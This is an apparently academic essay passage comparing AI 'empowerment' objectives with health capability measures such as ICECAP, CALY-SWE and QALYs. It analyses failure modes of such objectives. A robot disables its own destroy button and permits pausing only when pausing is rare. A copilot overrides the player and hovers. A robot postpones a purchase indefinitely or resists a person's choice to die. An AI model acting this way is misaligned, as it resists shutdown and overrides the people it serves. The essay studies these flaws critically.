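A robot that stopped counting people when they died would therefore gain most from the death of the least powerful person, whom the formula is supposed to protect. With ξ = 1, three people with 3, 3 and 1 bits have an aggregate power of 0.42. Dropping the person with 1 bit raises it to 2, while dropping one of the others raises it only to 0.68.

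Economists who study poverty know well that their most common measure, the head-count ratio, can fall when poor people die, because it is the share of living people who are poor. Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2021), in *Too Young to Die*, illustrate this with three imaginary societies, each with two newborns who are not poor. Society A also has two one-year-olds, both poor. In society B, one of these children has died, and in society C, both have. The head-count ratio falls from 2/4 in A to 1/3 in B and 0 in C, although no child has escaped poverty.

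Economists call this the mortality paradox, and real statistics can mislead in a similar way. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people in Botswana living in extreme poverty fell from 33.6% to 29.5%, while life expectancy fell from 63.6 years to 45.6. Judged by the poverty rate alone, life in Botswana had improved. The figures do not show that deaths caused the fall in poverty.

Averaging the poverty rate with a measure of early death does not solve the problem. In the three societies, the share of children born in the past two years who have died is 0, 25% and 50%. The average of this share and the poverty rate is 25% in A, 29% in B and 25% in C. Replacing one poor child with a dead one therefore worsens the result from A to B but improves it from B to C. This happens because the poverty rate is a share of the living, while the death rate is a share of everyone born. Baland and colleagues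 find the same flaw in the Human Poverty Index, which combines poverty with the risk of dying young.

### Keeping the dead in the count

Ravi Kanbur and Diganta Mukherjee proposed correcting poverty statistics by assigning imaginary incomes to people who died early. Those who would have been poor continue to count as poor. Baland and colleagues object that this treats an early death as a problem only if the person would have been poor. If two countries had the same number of poor people and the same number of early deaths, the one where fewer of the dead would have been poor would appear less deprived.

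They prefer to count an early death as a deprivation in itself:

total deprivation = (poor people + w × people who died too young) / (everyone alive + people who died too young).

The weight w determines how bad losing a year of life is compared with spending it in poverty. If w is 1, all three societies score 50%. If w is 2, A scores 50%, B 75% and C 100%. A person who has died counts until the year she would have reached a set age, which is 50 in most of the calculations. After that, she is left out of both the numerator and the denominator.

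Baland and colleagues argue that w should be at least 1. With a lower weight, keeping a poor person alive for another year would increase total deprivation. They also reason that if poor people thought death was better than poverty, many more would take their own lives. But the choice to stay alive is weak evidence about how good those lives are, because people may make it out of fear or for the sake of their families, and a young child cannot make it. Their rule is better understood as a moral decision that no policy should count the death of a poor person as progress.

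A second version of the index counts the whole loss in the year of death. Someone who dies at 20 loses 29 later years before the age of 50, and all 29 are counted at once. By this method, early deaths in 2015 accounted for 402 million lost years of life in the developing world, where 705 million people were living in poverty. Leaving out early death would have excluded at least 36% of the combined total.

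Either version could be used to repair the sum over time in Heitzig and Potham's formula. Counting a dead person every year corresponds to recording death at each step up to a fixed horizon. Counting all the lost years at once would let the model end at death, if the final penalty were large enough. To give the same scores as the ten-step horizon, the penalty would have to be 5.70 for death after two steps and 5.22 for death after three, instead of 1.

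The poverty index stops counting years of life at age 50, so keeping a 70-year-old alive does not change it. Years of sufficient capability have no such threshold for length of life. A robot with a fixed horizon would not have one either, and a step of life would count equally at any age if the person had the same power.

If the horizon and the set of people are both fixed, each extra step of life replaces a step of death. The penalty for that person and step falls from 1 to 2^(−ξI), so the step is worth

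1 − 2^(−ξI).

When η and ρ are 1, ranking by L gives the same order as ranking by the discounted sum of these values over every person and every step. The objective then works much like years of full capability. Each living moment scores between 0 and 1, and death scores 0. With ξ = 1, a person with 1 bit scores 0.5, 2 bits 0.75 and 3 bits 0.875.

Under these scores, five steps with 1 bit are worth 2.5 before discounting and three steps with 3 bits are worth 2.63, so the shorter life scores slightly higher. If ξ is 3, the five steps are worth 4.38 and the three are worth 2.99, so the longer life scores much higher. A designer might choose a high ξ to protect people who have little power, without realizing that it also makes the robot give up much of a person's freedom to keep her alive longer. CALY-SWE's developers asked the public how many years of life they would trade for greater capability,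 whereas Heitzig and Potham's formula sets this trade-off through ξ, which is chosen for its effect on inequality.

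## How pain and suffering affect the scores

Two people can live equally long and be able to do the same things, while one is in constant pain. Whether their scores differ depends on how the measure accounts for suffering. A questionnaire can cover suffering directly, as the EQ-5D does with its questions on pain or discomfort and on anxiety or depression. It can cover enjoyment instead, since people who suffer usually enjoy life less. Or a measure can leave feelings out, so pain lowers the score only when it limits what someone can do.

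Pain that disrupts most of a person's life would lower their score under any of these methods. The methods differ more for people who cope well. If a woman works and sees her friends despite her pain, her answer to a direct question about pain still records it, but her answer to a question about enjoyment doesn't if she enjoys herself anyway.

The table places each measure, including the ICECAP-SCM, a version of the ICECAP for end-of-life care:

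| Measure | Direct question about suffering | Question about enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| EQ-5D | Pain or discomfort; anxiety or depression | None |
| AQoL-8D | Pain; mental health | Happiness |
| ICECAP-A | None | Enjoyment and pleasure |
| ICECAP-O | None, apart from concern about the future | Enjoyment and pleasure |
| ICECAP-SCM | Physical suffering; emotional suffering | None |
| CALY-SWE | None, but one statement is about health | None |
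| Empowerment objectives | None | None |

CALY-SWE is the hardest measure to classify, because its health statement covers pain only if respondents think of pain as poor health. If a man with a bad back disagrees with that statement and completely agrees with the other five, his score is 1 − 0.154 − 0.078 = 0.77. If he regards his back as a nuisance and not a health problem, and so completely agrees with all six, his score is 1.

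### A life without enjoyment

Suppose a retired teacher has all the love and friendship she wants, no concern about the future, complete independence and everything that makes her feel valued, but pain leaves her with no enjoyment or pleasure at all. In the ICECAP-O values that Flynn and colleagues list, the top answer on enjoyment is worth 0.1660 and the bottom answer 0.0168. Her score is therefore

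1 − (0.1660 − 0.0168) = 1 − 0.149 = 0.85.

Someone who gives the second-best answer to every question, and so has "a lot" of the enjoyment he wants, scores 0.87, barely higher than the teacher. Losing all her independence would have lowered the teacher's score by 0.26. If doctors could restore her enjoyment for ten years, she would gain 1.5 years of full capability. An analyst would rank that gain below two extra years of life for someone with full capability.

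The low weight may reflect what older people care about. Proud and colleagues cite a study in which Swedish 70-year-olds rated enjoyment the least relevant of the five attributes and attachment the most relevant. But the respondents were judging a question about pleasure, and a person who can do without much pleasure may still badly want to be free of pain.

The enjoyment question also has no answer worse than being unable to have any enjoyment, so a bored man and a man in agony can both truthfully choose that answer and lose the same amount. The best answers on the EQ-5D are no pain and no anxiety or depression, so a healthy man who takes little pleasure in anything, but doesn't feel depressed, scores 1. But the EQ-5D does distinguish mild from extreme pain, and bad enough health can take the score below 0.

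In practice, pain that removed all enjoyment would probably change the teacher's other answers too. If she had some concern about the future, and could do many but not all of the things she wants to do for herself and others, her answers on security, control and role would lower her score to 0.70. Several studies have examined how much pain changes patients' answers in this way.

### Knee pain and arthritis

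*An analysis of the complementarity of ICECAP-A and EQ-5D-3 L* (Keeley, Coast and colleagues, 2016) compared the two questionnaires in 442 people with knee pain at the start of a British trial of exercise programmes. The participants' average EQ-5D score was 0.63, lower than the national average for their age. Their average ICECAP-A score was 0.88, higher than earlier studies had found in the general population. The lowest EQ-5D score was −0.18, which on that scale is worse than being dead, while the lowest ICECAP-A score was 0.34.

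The study shows that pain can lower a group's health score a good deal while its capability score still looks normal. It doesn't show that pain does no harm to capability, because these people had moderate pain and little anxiety or depression, and their average age was 63. Age may explain part of their high average capability score. Mitchell and colleagues, in their test of the QALY, found that people over 65 scored somewhat higher on the ICECAP-A than young adults with similar backgrounds and conditions.

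Keeley and colleagues also used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. The ten questions formed two groups. One group contained the EQ-5D questions on pain, mobility, self-care and usual activities. The other contained the EQ-5D question on anxiety and depression and the ICECAP-A questions on stability, attachment, achievement and enjoyment. The ICECAP-A question on independence belonged partly to both. The ICECAP-A therefore seems to register emotional suffering much better than physical pain, at least in people like these. The two groups of answers were still moderately related, so people in worse physical health tended to report less capability.

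Results from other illnesses fit this pattern. *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* (Mitchell, Al-Janabi and colleagues, 2015) compared 965 healthy people with 4,283 people who had one of seven conditions, using data from the same four-country survey as the test of the QALY. It used effect sizes to compare scales with different zero points. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

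| Condition | Loss of health (EQ-5D) | Loss of capability (ICECAP-A) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| Arthritis | 1.24 | 0.55 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Diabetes | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Heart disease | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Asthma | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hearing loss | 0.68 | 0.28 |

As in the averages from the test of the QALY, arthritis and depression differ little on health but greatly on capability. The researchers note that EQ-5D values are particularly sensitive to pain and physical problems, which helps explain why arthritis ranks so high on health.

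However, the effect depends heavily on how severe the arthritis is. People with mild arthritis had clearly worse health scores than healthy people (an effect size of 0.72) but no lower capability scores. People with severe arthritis averaged 0.257 on the EQ-5D, the lowest health score of any group, and 0.587 on the ICECAP-A, the third-lowest capability score. So ICECAP-A scores do fall when a painful illness is bad enough to disrupt the rest of a person's life. The study cannot show how much of the loss comes from pain itself, because the questionnaire used to classify severity covered physical function, mood, work and social life as well as pain.

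If a health service tried to maximize capability instead of health, people with aching joints who otherwise live normally would be among those who lose out. The researchers conclude that depression and severe illness would get higher priority, and that preventing mild illness other than depression would bring little benefit.

### What the ICECAP-A picks up in depression

*Assessing the validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure for adults with depression* (Mitchell, Al-Janabi and colleagues, 2017) looked more closely at the 617 people in this survey who had depression. About 60% of them said they could have only "a little" enjoyment and pleasure or none at all, compared with about 7% of healthy people. People with depression also scored lower on the other four attributes. Average ICECAP-A scores fell from 0.84 for people whose current symptoms were in the normal range to 0.47 for those with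 very severe symptoms, although the average was 0.71 for both mild and moderate depression.

Answers to a seven-question depression scale accounted for 42.7% of the variation in ICECAP-A scores and 30.2% of the variation in EQ-5D scores. This suggests that the ICECAP-A captures more of what depression does to people, even though it has no question about depression. Some of the gap may come from overlap between the questionnaires, because the depression scale asks about loss of pleasure, interest and hope, which are close to what the ICECAP-A covers. The gap was much smaller (37.2% and 34.3%) with a different scale, which asks how often people feel distressed in various ways.

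The results for individual questions on the distress scale suggest that the two questionnaires respond to different parts of distress. Among people who gave the same answers to the other nine questions, those who felt depressed only some of the time scored 0.12 higher on the EQ-5D than those who always felt depressed, but no higher on the ICECAP-A. People who always felt worthless scored 0.22 lower on the ICECAP-A than people who never did, while the difference on the EQ-5D was 0.08 and could be due to chance. The ICECAP-A may therefore depend more on whether people feel that their life has worth than on how low they feel. This evidence is weak because the ten questions overlap so much that estimates for any one of them are unreliable.

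A health questionnaire can also capture most of this loss if it has enough questions about mental health. Mitchell and colleagues tested the QALY by comparing people with the same health score. When they matched people on the EQ-5D, those with depression scored 0.122 lower on the ICECAP-A than healthy people, and those with arthritis scored 0.017 higher. When they matched people on the AQoL-8D, the gap for depression shrank to 0.010, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

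Depression may also affect the answers themselves. The comparison of seven conditions notes that a person's mood may influence how she perceives her capability. A depressed man may say that he cannot achieve anything when he can, the reverse of Sen's cheerful man. His low score would then reflect his despair, but only because he misjudged his abilities.

### Suffering at the end of life

A woman with a few weeks to live may have little chance of becoming independent or achieving new goals, whatever her doctors do. Pain relief may be the most valuable thing they can offer her. Pain relief would raise her ICECAP-A score mainly through the enjoyment question, which can add at most 0.18.

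The ICECAP-SCM, or Supportive Care Measure, deals with this through separate questions on physical and emotional suffering. It also has questions on dignity, having a say in one's care and being prepared for death. Proud and colleagues list it alongside the ICECAP-CPM, which assesses the well-being of people close to someone at the end of life.

Pain is a feeling, but being able to get relief from it is an ability, so a capability measure can include suffering. Two dying patients might be in the same pain, one because she turned down morphine to stay alert for her family and the other because her hospital has none. Only the first could have relief, just as the person who fasts could eat. They would score the same on a question about how much pain they feel, but the first would score higher on a question about how much relief they could have. For most patients the two questions would give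 similar results, since few people turn down relief that has no drawbacks.

Asking about suffering directly lets it lower the score, but not outweigh everything else. A patient who gives the worst answers on physical and emotional suffering still gets credit for having a say and for dignity. As with the other ICECAP measures, another week of agony cannot reduce her total.

### Equal options and unequal pain

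None of the empowerment objectives has a term for how a person feels. If two people can reach the same goals equally reliably and one is in agony, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives both the same individual power. An AI system that calculated what the depressed man could do might avoid his mistake about his abilities, but it would not record his despair.

One might reply that being free of pain is a goal that almost everyone has, so the system would try to bring it within reach. The trouble is that Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom treats all goals alike, and being in pain is also a possible goal. Suppose a woman can reliably go to any of eight places, and each goal specifies both where she is and whether she is in pain. Ignoring delay, her scores are:

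| Her situation | Goals within reach | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Always in pain | 8 | 3 bits |
| Never in pain | 8 | 3 bits |
| In pain or not, as she chooses | 16 | 4 bits |

A robot that maximized the power of a woman in pain would give her a painkiller to take whenever she liked, which is a good result. But its score would rise just as much if it gave a healthy woman a device for causing herself pain. And if the only treatment for the first woman were a permanent cure that left her no choice in the matter, providing it would not raise the robot's score.

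The designer could instead list the eight places and add freedom from pain as a ninth goal, with no matching goal of being in pain. Relieving the woman's pain would then raise her score from log₂ 8 = 3 bits to log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The robot would gain less by relieving the pain of someone who could reach more goals. For someone with a hundred other goals within reach, relief would add only 0.014 bits.

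Pain can still lower a score by changing what people do. If walking hurts a man so much that he stops visiting most floors of his building, his effective empowerment falls but his channel capacity does not, because he could still press the other lift buttons. His individual power depends on whether the robot's model predicts that pain would stop him reaching a floor he wanted to visit.

Pain can also impair decisions. In Heitzig and Potham's model of menus, a person choosing among eight options with β = 3 picks the one she wants 74% of the time and has 2.14 bits of power. If a migraine reduces β to 2, her success rate falls to 51% and her power to 1.08 bits. The robot would then have a reason to treat the migraine. But her score would rise just as much if the robot instead asked her to confirm each choice and this brought her success rate back to 74%. If she could think clearly despite the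 pain and the only effective painkiller made her drowsy, the drug would lower her score, and the robot might have a reason to discourage treatment.

### Whether people want to avoid suffering for its own sake

Defenders of empowerment can argue that a system does not need a separate concern for suffering, because people with enough power will deal with it themselves. Jacob Cannell makes a broad argument of this kind in the blog post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He argues that more wealth, health, knowledge and influence will nearly always help people get what they want in the long run, so an AI system can serve them by increasing their power, without a detailed model of their values. He adds that many human drives, including curiosity, the desire for status and fun, are means to empowerment or forms of it.

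A commenter on the post objected that this last claim could mean two things. People might be born wanting power and learn that fun and status help them get it, or evolution might have made people want fun and status directly, because ancestors with those desires tended to gain power and have more children. The commenter accepted the second version but rejected the first, since children and animals play long before they could know that play will be useful. If the second version is right, people want to have fun and not to suffer "as an end in itself", and a system whose only objective is their power will have a different goal for them than they have for themselves.

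Cannell replied that he mostly meant the second version, so the two largely agree about where these desires come from. He also conceded that pursuing empowerment alone would sacrifice some short-term benefits for long-term ones. His solution is for the system to learn what people value in the short term and use empowerment for the long term. He thinks short-term values are much easier to model, and he told another commenter that this is why the title contains the word "almost".

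For most pain, this is a sensible compromise, because a system needs to know little about a person to learn that she wants her toothache to stop. But the system would then protect people from suffering because of the values it had learned, not because of the empowerment objective.

The division also handles chronic pain badly. A woman of 40 wants to avoid pain at 70 for the same reason she wants relief from pain today. Suppose a treatment now would spare her years of pain in old age without changing what she will be able to do. A system that used learned values only for the near future would count the inconvenience of the treatment but not the benefit. Cannell could answer that if the system makes her powerful enough, she will be able to treat the pain when it comes. That is plausible if a treatment exists by then and she is able to ask for it.

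This answer works less well for people who cannot use power. A man with advanced dementia may be unable to say that he is in pain or to do anything about it. He can bring about very little whether or not he is in pain, so relieving it would barely change his empowerment. Short-term values would protect him only if the system could learn them from other people or from signs such as his facial expression. Pain relief would, however, directly raise his score on the ICECAP-SCM, as long as someone who knew him well could answer the questions for him.

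## When a person wants fewer options or a shorter life

Cannell's answer assumes that people will want to keep the power a system gives them, but people often use up options on purpose. A couple who put their savings into a house can't spend the money on anything else. A system rewarded for the range of things they could do may score lower once they buy the house, so it has a reason to delay or prevent the purchase.

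Suppose a woman can buy any one of eight houses but will never be able to move again. She has 3 bits of power before she buys and 0 afterwards, so a robot that tried to keep her power high would do best if she never finished choosing. But if the robot always stopped her just before she bought, the houses would not really be options and should not count toward her power. Whether they do count depends on how the robot calculates power.

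### A copilot that hovered

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested empowerment on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot shared the controls and could override the player's commands. It had no data on where the flags were, so it relied on the craft's movements and the player's last 20 inputs.

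There were two versions of the copilot. Both earned a reward when the craft landed in the right place, and one also earned a bonus for the player's empowerment:

reward = ordinary reward + c × empowerment,

where c sets the weight of the bonus. Instead of channel capacity, which takes too long to compute during a game, the researchers measured how widely the end points of ten simulated random flights were spread. They expected the bonus to favour a steady craft, which is easier to steer wherever the player wants to go.

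Each participant practised for 25 games and then played 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that earned the bonus, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also rated the second copilot higher for making parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale) and for how much in control they felt (4.7 against 3.6), but the difference in control was not significant after a correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that it steadied the craft but took away some of their control over the sideways thrusters.

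In tests with simulated pilots, the bonus raised successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7% when the pilot took the wrong action 30% of the time. It made almost no difference for a pilot that was slow to change its commands (38.4% without the bonus and 37.3% with it).

These results are for c = 0.001. When the researchers made c too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Landing would have ended the flight, and with it the wide spread of places the craft could still reach. Du and colleagues give no figures for this, so it is unclear how often it happened or how large c had to be. This is an early result from a simple game, but it shows the problem in a working system. Part of the explanation is that the substitute for empowerment, which was based on random flights, measured where the craft could go but did not account for the copilot stopping the player from landing it.

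In the comments on his blog post, Cannell replied that the game is too short to be a fair test. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot could live on the surface for years after a safe landing, landing would give her more options in the long run than hovering. Many real commitments, such as training for a profession, also give a person more options in the long run. His reply does not cover cases where the person would have fewer options even in the long run.

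### What later methods changed

Effective empowerment corrects part of the mistake. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the score depends on how the person and the assistant actually behave. If the assistant never lets her land, her actions have no influence on where she lands, and it gets no credit for landing sites she cannot use. The aim is to help people reach the states they want instead of every possible state. But landing ends the game and her influence with it, so an assistant could still gain by delaying the landing. The paper does not test the method on Lunar Lander.

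The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained is less exposed to the problem because it leaves design decisions to the programmer and cannot block them.

Copilots without an empowerment bonus can also hinder people. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) reports an experiment in which eight people played Lunar Lander. They landed in the right place 14% of the time on their own and 68.2% with an ordinary copilot, but the copilot reduced their autonomy. More than a quarter of the flights with this copilot ended in neither a successful landing nor a crash, compared with almost none when people flew alone. Participants preferred another form of assistance, which they found easier to use and which left them more control. Sharing the controls may itself therefore have caused some of the problems in the earlier experiment.

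Another remedy is to find out what the person wants to commit to. Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference in a simulation where a person stood in the middle of a grid with a block on each side. When the robot had to consider only two possible goals, one of them correct, both methods always worked, but goal inference took 2.57 steps on average and empowerment took 4.8. When the correct goal was missing from the robot's list, goal inference succeeded only 55% of the time, because the robot sometimes put a block on the place the person wanted to reach. The researchers suggest combining the two methods, though a combined system would still need to recognize when someone has made up her mind.

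### Asking again before obeying

Heitzig and Potham predict that their robot would sometimes ask a person to confirm an order, in case she gave it by mistake, and would then obey. They argue, as in the reply about the houses, that if the robot never carried out an order, the person could not reach the goal behind it and would have less power.

In their model, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The robot acts only after she has given the same answer k times in a row, counting the original order. If her answers differ, they start again. Each answer takes one step, and her discount factor γₕ is 0.99. Their formula gives the following results:

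| Answers needed (k) | Chance that the robot does what she wants | Goal-attainment capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.891 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.964 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.958 |
| 4 | 99.98% | 0.941 |

The best choice is two rounds, the order and one confirmation. A third would prevent a few more mistakes, but the harm from the delay would outweigh that benefit. Small details can change the result. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham did not discount the time taken by the final, successful round, and three rounds were best. More patient people would have to confirm more often, and with a discount factor of 0.9999, four rounds are best.

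Heitzig and Potham prove this result for the model, partly by numerical calculation. But they assume that the robot has already bound itself to obey after k matching answers and that it gives no weight to the person's later power (γᵣ = 0). The proof therefore covers how often the robot asks, not whether it obeys. A further theorem shows that a robot helping one perfectly rational person does at least as well by committing to a policy in advance, because she can plan better when she knows what it will do. However, the robot commits to the policy it would have followed anyway, which may not be prompt obedience.

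A robot that cares about later power has a reason to wait, as they note in the 2025 version. The house purchase shows how long the wait could be. They do not discuss this case, but one can work it out from their formula for long-term power. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9, ζ is 2, the other parameters in the formula are 1, and only the eight houses count as goals. The robot decides in advance how many steps pass before the woman owns the house she wants. The total penalty for her lack of power is then:

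| Steps until she owns the house | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.15 |
| 4 | 7.33 |
| 7 | 6.58 |
| 10 | 7.12 |
| 13 | 9.56 |

A longer wait keeps the choice open, but distant goals count for less. The penalty is lowest if she waits seven steps, although she could have the house after one. The delay may be longer if the robot can change its plan. After one step, the penalty from then on is 6.70 if she waits the remaining six steps and 6.58 if the robot starts a new seven-step wait. The robot could keep restarting the wait and postpone the purchase forever, unless it foresaw that it would do this.

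### Options that the robot expects people not to use

A person may also want to give up the robot's help for good. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Both buttons give the person more options, but she has less power while the robot is paused and permanently less if she destroys it. For most settings in this simple model, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. In their numerical example, the robot's help raises her power from 90 to 100. Unless she is very unlikely to destroy the robot, it leaves the pause button working only if her chance of pausing the robot at any step is below about 1 in 11.

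They expect the robot to treat means of self-harm in the same way. Having the means gives a person one more option now, but using them could cost her all the others. The robot would therefore provide them only if it thought that she would almost certainly not use them. In the 2026 version, this is a hypothesis "without formal analysis". The 2025 version derives it in a simple model with a pill that causes a permanent coma. The robot should provide the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any step is below about

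(1 − γᵣ)/γᵣ × v/x²,

where x is the number of other goals she can reach and v, which is less than 1, reflects how reliably she could use the pill if she wanted to. If γᵣ is 0.99 and x is 100, the chance must be below about one in a million.

The model supports the prediction, but it also implies that the robot would be less cautious with a person who has few options, even though she may most need protection. The fewer other goals she can reach, the less she has to lose in the robot's calculation, and the more readily it provides the pill. If she could reach only two others and v were close to 1, the limit would be about 1 in 300. This figure comes from the exact condition, because the formula above works only for large x.

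The same parameter, γᵣ, determines how long the woman waits for her house. If γᵣ is 0, the robot has no reason to make her wait or to withhold the pill. If γᵣ is high, it withholds the pill but also delays the purchase. The formula treats both the pill and the purchase as losses of future options that differ only in size.

### A decision to die after a long life

A commenter on Cannell's post, JenniferRM, asked what an empowering system would do if she spent 500 years climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and then decided to give up her existence. Cannell agreed that a system designed solely to maximize her empowerment would not want her to give up, but added that she might be powerful enough by then for its wishes not to matter. They disagree mainly about whether the system's preference is a fault.

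In JenniferRM's example, she isn't ill or acting on impulse, and she has had centuries to find out what life offers, so the usual reasons for stepping in don't apply. She argues that the proposal would have failed if she had to overpower the system, or negotiate with it, to get something she might validly want. She thinks the same applies to smaller sacrifices, because the system would object to anything that left her with less than the maximum.

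Another commenter, Stephen Zhao, gave everyday examples, such as tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. They accept fewer options for a while because they care about something else. He also worried about a person who wants to die but cannot, and who feels worse and worse. He cited the hovering copilot and concluded that human empowerment is not safe to maximize.

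Cannell replied that many of these people are exchanging one kind of power for another. The tourists, for example, spend money but gain knowledge and a good story to tell their friends. He accepted some real exceptions, such as an expensive meal eaten alone. Zhao thought it would be hard to decide how far ahead the system should look. If it looks only a short way ahead, it neglects people's futures, and if it looks too far, it never lets them spend their savings.

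Cannell argued that empowerment gives the right answer about death because a fully aligned system, one that acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, would also prevent it. He imagined a happy man called Bob who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray causes a benign brain tumour. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to intervene, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure. Cannell believes that suicidal thinking comes from suffering, and that nearly everyone would choose to end the suffering without dying if they could. He also argued that most possible versions of Bob would want to live, and that most other people would want him to live too.

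The case of Bob is convincing and resembles many real cases, in which a wish to die comes from treatable illness or pain. It does not settle JenniferRM's case, where there is nothing to cure. Outvoting her with the wishes of other people, or of versions of her that never existed, assumes the decision is not hers to make. A third commenter pointed out that euthanasia is legal in several countries and thought it was the moral choice in some situations.

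Even if Cannell is right about the ideal system, that system would save Bob because of what Bob himself would want, so it could in principle reach a different conclusion about JenniferRM. A system that maximized only empowerment would resist both deaths because each removes future options, and it could not distinguish the two cases.

### Well-being freedom and agency freedom

In lectures published in 1985, Sen distinguished two kinds of freedom. Well-being freedom is a person's freedom to live well herself. Agency freedom is her freedom to pursue whatever goals and values she considers important, even if they do nothing for her well-being. A surgeon who gets the chance to work in a war zone gains agency freedom, although going may make her life worse.

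JenniferRM's argument is about agency freedom. Cannell could accept that agency freedom is important and still want to save Bob, because the tumour has changed Bob's goals in a way he would have rejected. Sen's distinction does not settle whose goals count in such a case, but it explains why a person's being better off alive is not always a sufficient reason to overrule them.

Heitzig and Potham's individual power is closer to agency freedom than to well-being freedom, because it gives goals that would harm the person the same weight as any others. The conflict arises when the robot adds up her power over time. Her ability to make a final choice raises her score now, but making that choice lowers her score at every later step. Sen distinguishes the freedom to pursue one's goals from success in pursuing them, which he calls agency achievement. The robot's score does not count this success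 beyond the attainment of a single goal.

### Whether a capability measure does better

The ICECAP-A partly measures a person's ability to decide, mainly through its question on independence. The ICECAP-SCM covers this more directly, with a separate question about having a say in one's care. But both score every year after death as 0, whether or not the person chose to die.

Suppose patients with a serious illness score 0.70 on the ICECAP-A and will live for two years if they continue treatment or three months if they stop, with the same score either way. Continuing gives each patient 1.40 years of full capability, and stopping gives 0.18. Now suppose a hospital compels everyone to continue, and this lowers their independence rating from "many things" to "a few things". Their score falls by 0.072 to 0.628, so each patient has 1.26 years of full capability.

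By this measure, allowing patients to refuse raises the average only if fewer than about 12% of them refuse. The measure therefore values the choice as long as few people use it, and Heitzig and Potham's robot treats its destroy button and the coma pill the same way. The total does not reflect that the patients who stopped got what they wanted.

In practice, capability measures interfere less than empowerment objectives with a person's decision to accept fewer options or a shorter life. An official may use ICECAP scores to decide which services to fund, but a doctor still needs a competent patient's consent to treatment. A robot with an empowerment objective acts on its score directly, so it has no separate consent rule unless its designer adds one.

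A shorter life can yield more QALYs when a patient's health value is negative, whether or not she wants to live. If someone in full health decides after a long life that she has lived long enough, each year she gives up counts as a full QALY lost.

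## What an AI objective could take from capability measures

Health economists have worked for years on questions that designers of empowerment objectives are only starting to face, such as which abilities to count and how to compare a longer life with a better one. An AI objective could borrow five features of their measures: a short list of capabilities with weights from a survey, a level of capability that counts as "enough", a direct question about suffering, a value for death, and the practice of asking people about their own lives.

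Suppose a robot can arrange one of two treatments for a seriously ill woman. One would give her six years in constant pain, with 3 bits of individual power in each year. The other would give her three comfortable years, but she would be weaker and have only 2 bits in each. These figures are invented, and they assume that the pain takes away none of her options. The simplest objective multiplies bits by years, scores every year after death as 0 and ignores discounting. The painful years then score 6 × 3 = 18 and the comfortable years 3 × 2 = 6, although many people in her position might prefer the comfortable years.

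### A short list with public weights

To use a list, a designer would replace the count of goals with a few headings, such as independence and social relations. The robot would estimate a person's level under each heading and add up the levels, using weights from a survey. Options that fit under no heading would not count, so the robot would gain nothing by connecting someone to seven useless switches. It would also have less reason to replace a patient's own home with three squalid care homes.

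A list can also exclude harmful abilities. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) gives the example of being able to become a hitman, which conflicts with human flourishing. A neutral count of possible goals that includes both becoming a hitman and becoming a nurse gives them equal credit.

The main drawback is that public weights may not fit the individual. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) describes a relative who buys a monitoring system for an older person because he values her safety, although she cares more about her privacy. On CALY-SWE, feeling more secure could raise her score by up to 0.116. CALY-SWE has no separate statement about privacy, so losing it would lower her score only if she thought of it as a loss of political or civil rights.

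Adding up the levels also allows a robot to trade one capability for another. On the ICECAP-A, taking away all of someone's enjoyment lowers the score by at most 0.184, while raising her from no love and friendship to "quite a lot" adds 0.213, so a robot that could make this trade would do so. The sum also leaves out how parts of a good life depend on one another. For this reason, *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues that AI should actively help people to flourish, does not choose a single theory of the good life. Virtues, for example, help people to achieve meaningful goals, and achieving them brings satisfaction.

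Using a list of capabilities does not necessarily change the result for the woman in pain. If pain removes all her enjoyment but she gives the top answer to the other four ICECAP-A questions, she scores 0.816, and six such years are worth 4.90 years of full capability. Three comfortable years in which she gives the second-best answer to every question are worth 2.55. The comfortable years would score higher only if pain reduced her ICECAP-A score below about 0.42, slightly lower than the score for giving the second-lowest answer to every question.

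### A level of "enough"

A designer could also count individual power only up to a set level. With a limit of 5 bits, or 32 options that a person can reach with certainty, the robot would have no reason to stop a couple from buying a house if they would still have more than 5 bits afterwards. It would also have no reason to give more power to someone already at the limit.

However, the robot would have no reason to protect anything above the limit. Someone with 10 bits can choose among 1,024 certain outcomes, and reducing these to 32 would leave her score unchanged. Heitzig and Potham rule out a strict limit, because their axioms require aggregate power to rise whenever anyone's power rises. Their formula already gives less weight to each additional bit. In the version with a fixed horizon and ξ = 1, a person's first bit adds 0.5 to her score for that step and her fourth adds 0.06.

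It is also unclear how anyone would choose the limit. Kinghorn's workshop participants could discuss whether "quite a lot" of love and friendship was enough, but few people have a view about how many bits of empowerment they need. Meili and colleagues built the threshold into the wording of CALY-SWE, whose top score is meant to represent enough capability for a flourishing life. In their example, if $50,000 a year is enough, any income above that adds nothing to a person's capability. To help choose the wording, they tested three versions of the questions, some stricter than others, on 500 people each.

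They also think society aims for long, healthy lives and full political rights for everyone, but is much less ambitious about equalizing wealth. A single limit in bits cannot reflect these different levels of ambition. A designer who wanted a separate limit for each thing would need a list of those things as well.

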